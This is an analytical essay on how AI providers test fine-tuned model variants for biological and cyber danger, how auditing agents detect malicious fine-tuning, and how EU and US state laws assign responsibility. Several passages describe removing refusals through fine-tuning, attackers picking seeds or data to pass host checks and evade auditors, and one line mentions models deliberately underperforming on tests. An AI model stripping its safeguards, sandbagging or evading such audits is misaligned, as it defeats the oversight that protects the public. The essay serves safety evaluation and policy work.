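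The trial can't rule out that AI helped, because so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is evidence against a very large effect for novices using those models. Many of the same models did well on written biology tests, which suggests that test scores shouldn't be treated as a measure of danger.

Participants' experiences help explain the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Novices often couldn't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, as an expert might have.

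The models available in the trial included o3, which outscored even the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss, which can't read images, probably wouldn't have been much more useful to the same novices. But Hong and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned model, and they warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Specialist training could matter more than the average result suggests. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools trained specifically for biology make significantly fewer such errors. If someone fine-tuned a model to correct the mistake that stops most novices, the practical difference could be large even if the model's overall score rose only slightly. A model could also gain 20 points on theory questions without helping anyone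 in the laboratory.

The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists and none about hacking. Skilled users can tell good suggestions from bad ones. In a cyberattack, the model can often carry out the steps itself, so a user's lack of skill may not stop a higher-scoring model from causing real damage.

### What gpt-oss can't show about stronger models

For some newer models, the developer has already answered the question OpenAI asked about gpt-oss. OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry weeks before it released gpt-oss. Anthropic had activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

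The danger with these models is that fine-tuning will remove the refusals that keep customers from using a capability the model already has. The gpt-oss experiment shows that a skilled team can remove nearly all refusals while keeping the model's abilities.

The 2025 experiment is a poor guide to how much new skill a stronger model would gain from specialist training. In hacking, bad time management and clumsy use of tools held gpt-oss back. Specialist training might enable a newer model without those problems to carry out successful attacks, or it might add almost nothing because the model is already so capable.

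Government testing in 2026 hasn't settled this either. AISI's low-effort tests of open-weight models say little about what months of specialist fine-tuning might add.

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune, are a closer match for gpt-oss because they score fairly close to it on Epoch AI's general index. If they respond to training in roughly the same way, a customer could remove their refusals but would struggle to make them much better at biology or hacking. Someone would have to run the experiment again to find out whether the same is true of Kimi K3 or any open-weight model near today's frontier.

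## Can tests of a few variants speak for the rest?

Repeating OpenAI's experiment on a stronger model would add one or two more fine-tuned variants to the evidence. A provider that opens a fine-tuning service may end up hosting thousands. None of those exist when the provider decides whether to open the service, so it can test only variants it has made itself.

Testing a random sample of variants can show how often ordinary customers accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, but it is almost no help against a customer who sets out to make a dangerous model. To address that risk, the provider needs a worst-case test or a check on every variant, and both have serious weaknesses.

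### The same recipe can give different results

Two variants can differ even when the customer changes nothing. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two popular general-purpose datasets, each with 14,624 question-and-answer pairs, none about safety. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including a follow-up experiment, they had 150 checkpoints.

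They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, and an automated judge counted how many each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning on this harmless data made both models fulfill many more of them, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A customer who ran both jobs would have had no reason to expect any difference.

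Some of that gap may come from randomness in the test. The extreme case came from tests at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0.7 its answers vary from one run to the next. When the researchers repeated the test on the same model, the score changed, generally more for fine-tuned models than for base models. One variant refused a request for racist abuse on one run and wrote the abuse on another.

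Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama variants more compliant on average and had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Even for Llama, the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one variant might have reached the opposite conclusion. Models can also be inconsistent without fine-tuning. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, in tests of four models on 876 prompts, 14.3% of the prompts fell below its cut-off for stable answers when the seed and temperature varied.

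The effect of longer training is also hard to predict. In the 150-checkpoint study, compliance either kept rising after the first pass or stayed at its new, higher level. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on five datasets and found that safety usually got worse during the first two passes and then recovered. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, the only model in both studies. A host that lets customers keep several checkpoints therefore can't assume that the last one is the least safe.

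In the follow-up experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and compliance rose far less. This suggests that most of the increase comes from unfamiliar material in the training data rather than from the training process itself. If so, a provider that tests variants trained on support tickets learns little about variants trained on medical notes.

Results from open-weight models may not apply to a hosted service either. When the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI, the variants were on average less compliant than the base model. The researchers suspected that OpenAI was adding safeguards during or after training. But results varied widely between seeds, and a few answers were more abusive than anything the base model had produced.

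### Why one published score isn't enough

Suppose a provider sets its limit at 75% on this test. The Llama variant passes with one seed and fails with the other. A single published score would depend partly on luck, and a dishonest provider could train five variants and report the best. Publishing all five results would be much more informative.

The choice of test can also reverse the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. The resulting model was safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

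Automated judges also make mistakes. After the researchers trained models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, some of the models answered harmful requests the same way, and the judge classed many of these replies as unsafe. One model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% after this kind of training, although a reply of "C" wouldn't help anyone commit a crime. A variant that our chemical supplier trained to reply only with catalogue numbers might fail a safety test for the same reason.

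Results may also vary because of the test itself. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer described fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. The variant passed OpenAI's automatic check, but when the customer later trained again with the same dataset, seed and settings, the new variant failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, so the fault may have been in the check. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why a published result should identify the version of the test as well as the model.

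These studies mostly measured whether models would answer, not whether they had dangerous skills. A variant's knowledge of chemistry may well vary less from seed to seed than its refusals, since models can lose nearly all their refusals and keep roughly the same capability scores. Someone would have to repeat the 150-checkpoint study with dangerous-capability tests to find out.

### What 60 clean results prove

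Suppose a host picks 60 customers' variants at random, tests them, and all 60 pass. If a share *p* of all its variants would fail, the chance of getting 60 passes in a row is:

**(1 − p)⁶⁰**

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the host can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 4.9% of its variants would fail. In a service with 10,000 variants, up to about 490 could still fail.

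| Variants tested, all passing | 95% upper bound on the failing share | Failures this allows per 10,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true number could be zero. But if 1% of the variants would fail, the host would still have a 55% chance of seeing 60 clean results. One failure among the 60 would raise the upper bound to about 7.7%. If all 60 pass but the test misses half of the variants that should fail, the bound rises to 9.7%.

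The calculation works only if the host draws its sample at random from the variants it wants to describe. A hosted service has a complete list of variants once customers have started training. Before that, it could open to a small group and sample their variants, but the first customers may differ from later ones. The host would also need a new sample after adding a base model or a training method.

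Nobody has a complete list of the fine-tuned variants of open-weight models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines nine public variants of one small model and five of another. It acknowledges that its selection favors well-documented variants and isn't a uniform random sample. People who fine-tune a model to commit a crime are unlikely to publish it with good documentation.

### Why random samples miss attackers

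If one of the 10,000 customers is an attacker with a single variant, a random sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it. A sample of 3,000 would still miss it 70% of the time. Test results for the other variants don't show whether the attacker's is dangerous, because he chose his training data for a different purpose.

An attacker can also exploit the variation between training runs. An honest customer usually trains once and accepts the result, but an attacker can run the same training recipe with ten seeds and keep the most useful variant. If he knows roughly what the host tests, he can look for training data that produces a passing variant.

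The host's 4.9% is therefore a limit on how common failures are, not on how bad the worst one could be. That makes it useful for harms that add up over many customers, such as insulting replies or poor medical advice, but much less useful for biological weapons, where one variant out of 10,000 might be enough to cause serious harm.

### Three ways to test

A provider can combine three designs, which answer different questions:

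| | Random sample of customers' variants | Deliberate worst case | Automatic audit of every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it measures** | How often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong | How dangerous a skilled team can make the model | Which training jobs look malicious |
| **When it's possible** | Once customers have trained variants | Before access opens | After each job, before the customer can use the variant |
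| **Main weakness** | It will probably miss a rare attacker. | A weak attempt produces a misleadingly low score. | It misses some attackers and flags some honest customers. |
| **Use with open weights** | Only for variants that people share | Yes | No, except on a host's own service |

In the worst-case design, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, a strong team tries to fine-tune the model past the capability threshold. If that team fails, weaker teams should fail too, so one variant can stand in for thousands without any sampling.

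The result applies only to the base model the team started from. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found no consistent effect of fine-tuning on safety, because the outcome depended on the training method and the base model. Google's Gemma became less safe in all 11 categories of harm tested, while Llama was the most stable. A provider that offers five base models would need five worst-case tests, or a good reason to think one of the models is the most dangerous.

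#### Auditing every variant

An automatic audit is meant to catch the attacker. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an auditor built from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The auditor can read the customer's training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It can also run a set of 330 harmful requests and adapt them to anything suspicious in the data. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

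The researchers tested the auditor on eight malicious variants and five benign ones, with 20 audits of each. All eight malicious variants had got past existing defenses on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With the best set of tools, the auditor detected the malicious variants in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%), at a false-positive rate of 1%. Running the 330 requests unchanged, without looking at the training data, detected them in only 19.4% of audits at the same false-positive rate. The difference suggests that access to the training data helps detection, and the weaker design is the closest of those tested to the automatic checks that hosts run now.

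The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which were repeated audits of just five benign variants. Even if all 100 had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The detection rate also depends heavily on how many false alarms a host will accept. With the same tools and no false alarms allowed, it fell to 6.2%.

If both published rates held in a service with 10,000 variants, ten of them malicious, the auditor would catch about six of the ten. It would also flag about 100 honest customers, so only around one in 19 alarms would be real. An attacker might escape detection more often than these averages suggest by choosing a kind of attack that the auditor caught much less often than others.

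Some false alarms had a reasonable basis. Egler and colleagues found that fine-tuning had slightly weakened the refusals of some benign variants, and the auditor detected this. Other false alarms are more worrying for honest customers. The auditor gave high risk scores to a variant trained on a dataset about proteins and disease because it misclassified the dataset as false medical information.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for audits than for full capability tests. A simple audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. The researchers got the best detection rate by running ten simple audits and having another auditor review them and investigate further. This caught 49.4% of the malicious variants with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single simple audit. It would presumably cost more than $10 per variant, which is still modest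 next to the price of training.

Egler and colleagues don't consider their auditor ready for production, because attackers could still evade it often. It looks for malicious training and harmful answers but doesn't measure how much a variant would help somebody build a weapon, so a customer with a legitimate-looking dataset could make a model more skilled without triggering it. The researchers used the weaker Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 made it refuse weapons-related content. An audit is therefore best used to decide which variants need a proper capability test.

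### When a low score reflects a weak attempt

A worst-case test can stand in for other variants only if the testers bring out at least as much dangerous capability as any likely attacker could. Evaluators call a failure to bring out everything a model can do "under-elicitation". It can result from a lack of skill, data or computing power. A team without a virologist may not recognize which training examples are good. A team that relies on public papers may lack material that a state laboratory has, and one with little computing time may have to stop training while the model is still improving.

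*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if testers don't report how they elicited a model's capabilities, their claims about those capabilities apply only to the configuration they tested. It cites work by METR in which results on certain tasks varied much more with elicitation than with model version. If that also holds for fine-tuning, readers may learn more from knowing how hard the testers tried to elicit capabilities than from knowing which version they tested.

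Suppose two teams fine-tune the same base model, which scores 52 on an invented test with a danger threshold of 65. Each trains for three weeks and ends at 58:

| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A** | 52 | 57 | 58 | 58 |
| **Team B** | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 |

Team A seems to have reached the limit of its method. Team B's model was still gaining two points a week, and at that rate it would cross the threshold in the seventh week. A report that gave only the final scores would make the two attempts look equally reassuring. Even Team A's result shows only the limit of its own method, and a better dataset might raise the score further.

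A provider could test its team's skill by asking it to recover an ability that someone has hidden in a model. If the team can't, its failure to find a dangerous ability is little evidence that the ability is absent. Success is weaker evidence that the team is skilled enough, because recovering a hidden ability is easier than teaching a model a new one.

The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to separate problems that an attacker could easily fix, such as poor prompts or faulty tools, from real limits on what the model can do. It also recommends leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating results as valid only for a limited time. Testers should also check whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

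Even with these precautions, a low score can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A provider can honestly claim only that a team with stated resources tried to make the model dangerous and didn't get it past a stated level of capability.

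### What a report should disclose

Existing safety policies tend to be vague about attackers' resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 75% for matching its elicitation efforts to what attackers could do. The policy named fine-tuning as a technique and promised to take attackers' resources into account, but it lost marks partly for not explaining what those resources were. The assessment suggested also specifying how much computing power the fine-tuning would use.

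For readers to judge whether a few tested variants can stand in for the rest, a provider would need to disclose:

- how it chose the variants, from how many, and over what period
- how many times it trained and tested each one, with the highest and lowest scores as well as the average
- which attacker it had in mind, and how the team's skills, data and computing power compared with his
- whether scores were still rising when the team stopped
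- for an automatic audit, its detection and false-positive rates, and how many different malicious and benign variants those rates come from
- which version of the test it used, and when it will repeat it

The provider should also publish its danger threshold before it sees the results. METR says developers should ideally set thresholds publicly and not change them for each new model, though it accepts that this is difficult when tests change. As a compromise, it suggests developers regularly update their thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

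Finally, readers need to know what the provider decided not to try. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report notable disagreements about how to interpret the results. In an appendix to its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI listed both the outside reviewers' recommendations it adopted and those it didn't. A reader who thinks one of the rejected tests was essential can give the result less weight.

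## Does the provider or the customer answer for a fine-tuned model?

The provider built the base model and offers it for fine-tuning, while the customer chooses the training data and decides what the variant is for. European and American laws on advanced AI put most duties on the provider, but none of them expressly requires anyone to test an ordinary customer's variant for dangerous capabilities. Our chemical supplier would have no testing duty under any of these laws.

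### What each side can know and prevent

The best reason to hold the provider responsible is that it knows the model. It can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, hire biologists and hackers to help, and use one result for thousands of customers. It also earns money from fine-tuning and sets the terms. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers of the most advanced models are best placed to invent safety practices, but that their incentives don't match the public interest. It therefore recommends that regulators and third parties closely watch how developers meet their duties.

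The customer knows things about its data that the provider doesn't. Suppose a drug company fine-tunes a model on its records of which compounds poisoned laboratory animals. The provider's screeners might see only a table of codes and numbers, while the company's chemists know what the model could learn from it. The company also decides whether to offer the fine-tuned model only to ten of its own toxicologists or to anyone who visits its website.

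| | Provider that hosts the model | Provider that published the weights | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model's dangerous capabilities** | Can test them with refusals removed | Can do the same before release | Knows little beyond what the provider publishes |
| **Training data** | Can inspect it, but may not understand it | Never sees it | Chose it |
| **Use of the variant** | Can monitor requests, within privacy limits | Sees nothing | Knows its own purpose and controls who gets access |
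| **Stopping misuse** | Can block the variant or close the account | Can't recall the weights | Can withdraw the variant, if it wants to |

Requiring customers to test their fine-tuned models and report the results would make careless companies more careful, but someone planning to poison people won't report honestly. When the provider hosts the fine-tuning, only the provider can stop that person, and once it releases a model's weights, it no longer can.

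Answering for a fine-tuned model can also mean paying for the harm it causes. The laws below mainly cover testing and reporting, and other laws mostly determine who is liable for harm.

### The European Union's one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If the model carries "systemic risk", the provider must evaluate it, test it adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

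Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

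#### The supplier's 500 emails

The amount of computing is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Our supplier trains the same model the provider did, so it can simply compare the amounts of text. Suppose the supplier has 500 emails with replies, each pair 400 tokens long, and the training goes through them three times. That makes 600,000 tokens. If the original training used ten trillion tokens (also invented), the supplier's share is:

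**600,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.000006%**

The supplier would need about 5.6 million times as much training to reach one-third.

Customers often can't find out how much computing was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the supplier's job takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, using the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Even the lower limit is more than 90,000 times that.

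So the supplier does not become a provider, and the duties stay with the company that made the base model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the limit.

#### Dangerous fine-tuning can be cheap

Most dangerous fine-tuning would fall below it too. Judging by the chips and hours they used, O'Brien and colleagues spent about 10²⁰ operations on each attempt to restore missing biology knowledge, hundreds of times fewer than the lower limit. Removing refusals can take far fewer.

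The relative limit can also, oddly, make someone a provider for a small modification but not for a much larger one. Someone who uses 4 × 10²² operations to modify a small model trained with 10²³ becomes a provider, but someone who uses 10²⁵ on a model trained with 10²⁶ does not, although the second job is 250 times larger and the model is probably much more capable. The European Commission (2025) defends the relative limit because the same change takes more computing on a larger model. That makes the limit a fair way to divide paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a modified model is.

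The Commission calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" and says it may change its approach. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could also argue that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But its FAQ describes the figure as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, so customers have good reason to rely on it. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

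#### What the original provider still has to cover

The Commission shifts the duty for modifications above the limit because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and include them in its own risk assessment, but the Commission doesn't say how or require the provider to test sample variants.

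Hosted fine-tuning makes it even harder for the provider to disclaim responsibility. The European Commission says in a footnote that who modified a model should be assessed case by case, and that control of the weights may be an important factor when customers fine-tune through a provider's servers. OpenAI keeps the weights of its hosted variants, so it might count as the modifier. The Commission treats any further development by the original provider as part of the same model's life, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess that risk throughout. If OpenAI is the modifier, it must therefore also assess the systemic risk of customers' variants of such a model.

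That reading is plausible but untested, and it doesn't settle what happens on Azure, where OpenAI developed the model but Microsoft runs the fine-tuning service.

The Commission does not accept safeguards, such as access controls, as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk class, so the provider still has the duties that come with that class. Safeguards do count toward the provider's duty to reduce the risk.

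A harder case is METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains an open model and publishes the new weights. If the start-up uses less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, it probably has no provider duties, even if it has made the model far more useful to an attacker. The original developer may not know the new version exists. If the start-up uses more than a third and the original model has systemic risk, the start-up must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties, including evaluation. Its technical documentation only has to cover its changes. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the original provider may have duties at the same time.

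#### What becomes public, and when fines begin

Under European rules, providers disclose test results mainly to the authorities. A provider must include its evaluation results in technical documentation and give that to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets a summary of the training content. Companies that build on the model get separate documentation of its capabilities and limits, which would help our supplier a little.

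Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice or by other adequate means. The code's measures are more specific than the Act's, so a company that signs it may have to disclose more. The code is for providers, so the supplier has no code to sign.

According to its FAQ, the Commission can enforce all these duties with fines from August 2, 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to make those models comply. The later deadline applies to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI will have shut both down by then, so it will matter mainly to anyone still offering them elsewhere.

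### Three American state laws

The United States has no comparable federal law, and California's first attempt at a state law failed. An early draft of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. They would have had to leave a safety margin and allow for "posttraining modifications", which would include fine-tuning. The draft excluded derivative models from this determination, so the original developer would have had to anticipate how others might modify its model. The bill changed considerably before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

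#### California's undefined "substantially modified"

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself, and our supplier uses far less. If OpenAI used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train GPT-4.1, the law doesn't cover that model or its variants.

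A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. "Deploy" includes making a model available for "modification", so offering a new frontier model for fine-tuning clearly counts as deployment. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

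The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. OpenAI could decide that a new reinforcement-training run on its own model qualifies and that a customer's fine-tuning on 500 emails doesn't.

It is also unclear whether a hosted variant is the developer's modified model or the customer's. OpenAI runs the training and serves the result, which favors treating the variant as the developer's. But if every variant of a frontier model needed its own report, a host with 10,000 variants would have to publish 10,000 reports, and nothing in the law suggests that legislators wanted that.

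Developers also choose how to assess the risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If the framework requires testing a version fine-tuned to be dangerous, the public gets at least a summary of the result. Otherwise, the developer can comply without running that test.

The law is stricter in one respect than the companies' usual argument about marginal risk. When developers assess catastrophic risk, they can leave out information that is publicly accessible in much the same form only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a biology textbook. They must still count information that is otherwise available only from a rival's free chatbot.

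Developers can redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years. A developer could therefore withhold a dangerous fine-tuning recipe and still disclose that it had done so.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law and copied that law's requirements for safety frameworks, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Like California's law, the act uses the phrase "substantially modified" without defining it. But IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that a new office in the state's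 financial regulator can issue rules to implement the act. That office could say when fine-tuning requires a new report.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. A cloud company that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model for customers would apparently have no duties for that model, even though it can inspect the fine-tuning data and refuse the job.

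The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, to check whether the developers keep their promises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

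The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. If the developer promised in its framework to test fine-tuned versions, an auditor could find out whether it had run those tests, which Adler couldn't do from OpenAI's public reports. If the developer made no such promise, the auditor would have nothing to check on that point.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million in California and, in the other two states, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, so someone injured by an attacker who used a fine-tuned variant couldn't sue under it.

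All three laws also require frontier developers to report disasters and certain other serious incidents involving their models, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If a customer's variant of a frontier model helped somebody kill more than 50 people, the developer would presumably have to report it. These laws would not require the customer to do so.

#### Federal guidance

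The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, has issued guidance on managing the misuse of AI models. The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige a provider or a customer to test anything. It could still have some legal effect, because the three state laws require large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. If a developer committed in its framework to following NIST's guidance, an Illinois auditor could check whether it did.

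President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also relies on cooperation. It set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

### What each text requires

"Silent" in this table means that the text neither requires nor rules out the test or publication.

| Instrument | Must anyone test fine-tuned variants? | Who? | Is anything published? |
|---|---|---|---|
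| **EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines** | Below one-third of the original computing, silent on separate tests. Above it, yes, if the base model has systemic risk. | The original provider assesses the risk of its own model. Above the limit, the modifier evaluates the new one. | A summary of training content. Evaluation results go to the AI Office on request. Silent on publishing variants' scores. |
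| **EU code of practice** | No duty on anyone who hasn't signed | Providers that choose this way of complying with the Act | Signatories may have to disclose more than the Act requires. |
| **California SB 53** | Silent | The large developer, if its own framework calls for such tests | Summaries of risk assessments for new or "substantially modified" frontier models |
| **New York RAISE Act, from January 2027** | Silent, though the new office could issue rules | As in California | As in California |
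| **Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028** | Silent | As in California, with an auditor to check compliance | The same summaries, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report |
| **California SB 1047, early draft, never law** | No separate safety determination for derivatives | The original developer had to allow for later modification. | Nothing, because the bill failed |
| **NIST guidance** | No, it is voluntary. | Developers that choose to follow it | No duty to publish |

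### Small firms, open weights and vague rules

Small firms worry that they will have to pay for tests they can't run. Current laws largely avoid putting them in that position. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the EU's one-third rule both spare ordinary customers.

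They could still be affected indirectly, because a provider that has to answer for its customers' variants may raise prices or turn away anyone who works with chemicals. The most sensible response is to require worst-case tests of each base model and reserve individual tests for suspicious or specialized datasets. Our supplier would then pay a tiny share of one test, while the drug company with the poisoning records might have to pay for its own.

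Exempting small developers is riskier than exempting small customers. In California, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to an Assembly committee analysis of the bill's amendments. A start-up with wealthy investors could therefore release a very capable model for fine-tuning without publishing any risk assessment. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, which might then require more laws.

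Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, which is that they could not possibly meet a duty to answer for variants they never see, and that such a duty could end open releases. Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 1047, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The bill's early draft would have been especially hard on open-weight developers, because no test can prove that nobody will ever fine-tune a model into something hazardous.

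The complaint is much less convincing if providers only have to make a serious attempt to fine-tune a model for dangerous capabilities before release and report the results. OpenAI did roughly that with gpt-oss. The EU also excuses qualifying open-source providers from some paperwork, but only if their models don't have systemic risk. I think that is the right place to draw the line, since publishing a model's weights doesn't show how dangerous it could become after fine-tuning.

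The remaining objection is that developers write too many of the rules themselves. In California they choose the tests and decide what "substantially modified" means. Schuett and colleagues partly defend this kind of regulation. They argue that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and can encourage companies to tick boxes. If a law named one chemistry test for every variant, companies might soon be running an obsolete test thousands of times.

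But they recommend starting with broad principles only if regulators and third parties closely supervise how companies apply them, and they expect the rules to become more specific over time. Illinois will have auditors from 2028, but they will mostly measure companies against the companies' own frameworks. Legislators could close much of the gap by requiring any large developer that lets others fine-tune a frontier model to state whether it tested a version fine-tuned to be dangerous and, if it did not, to explain why.
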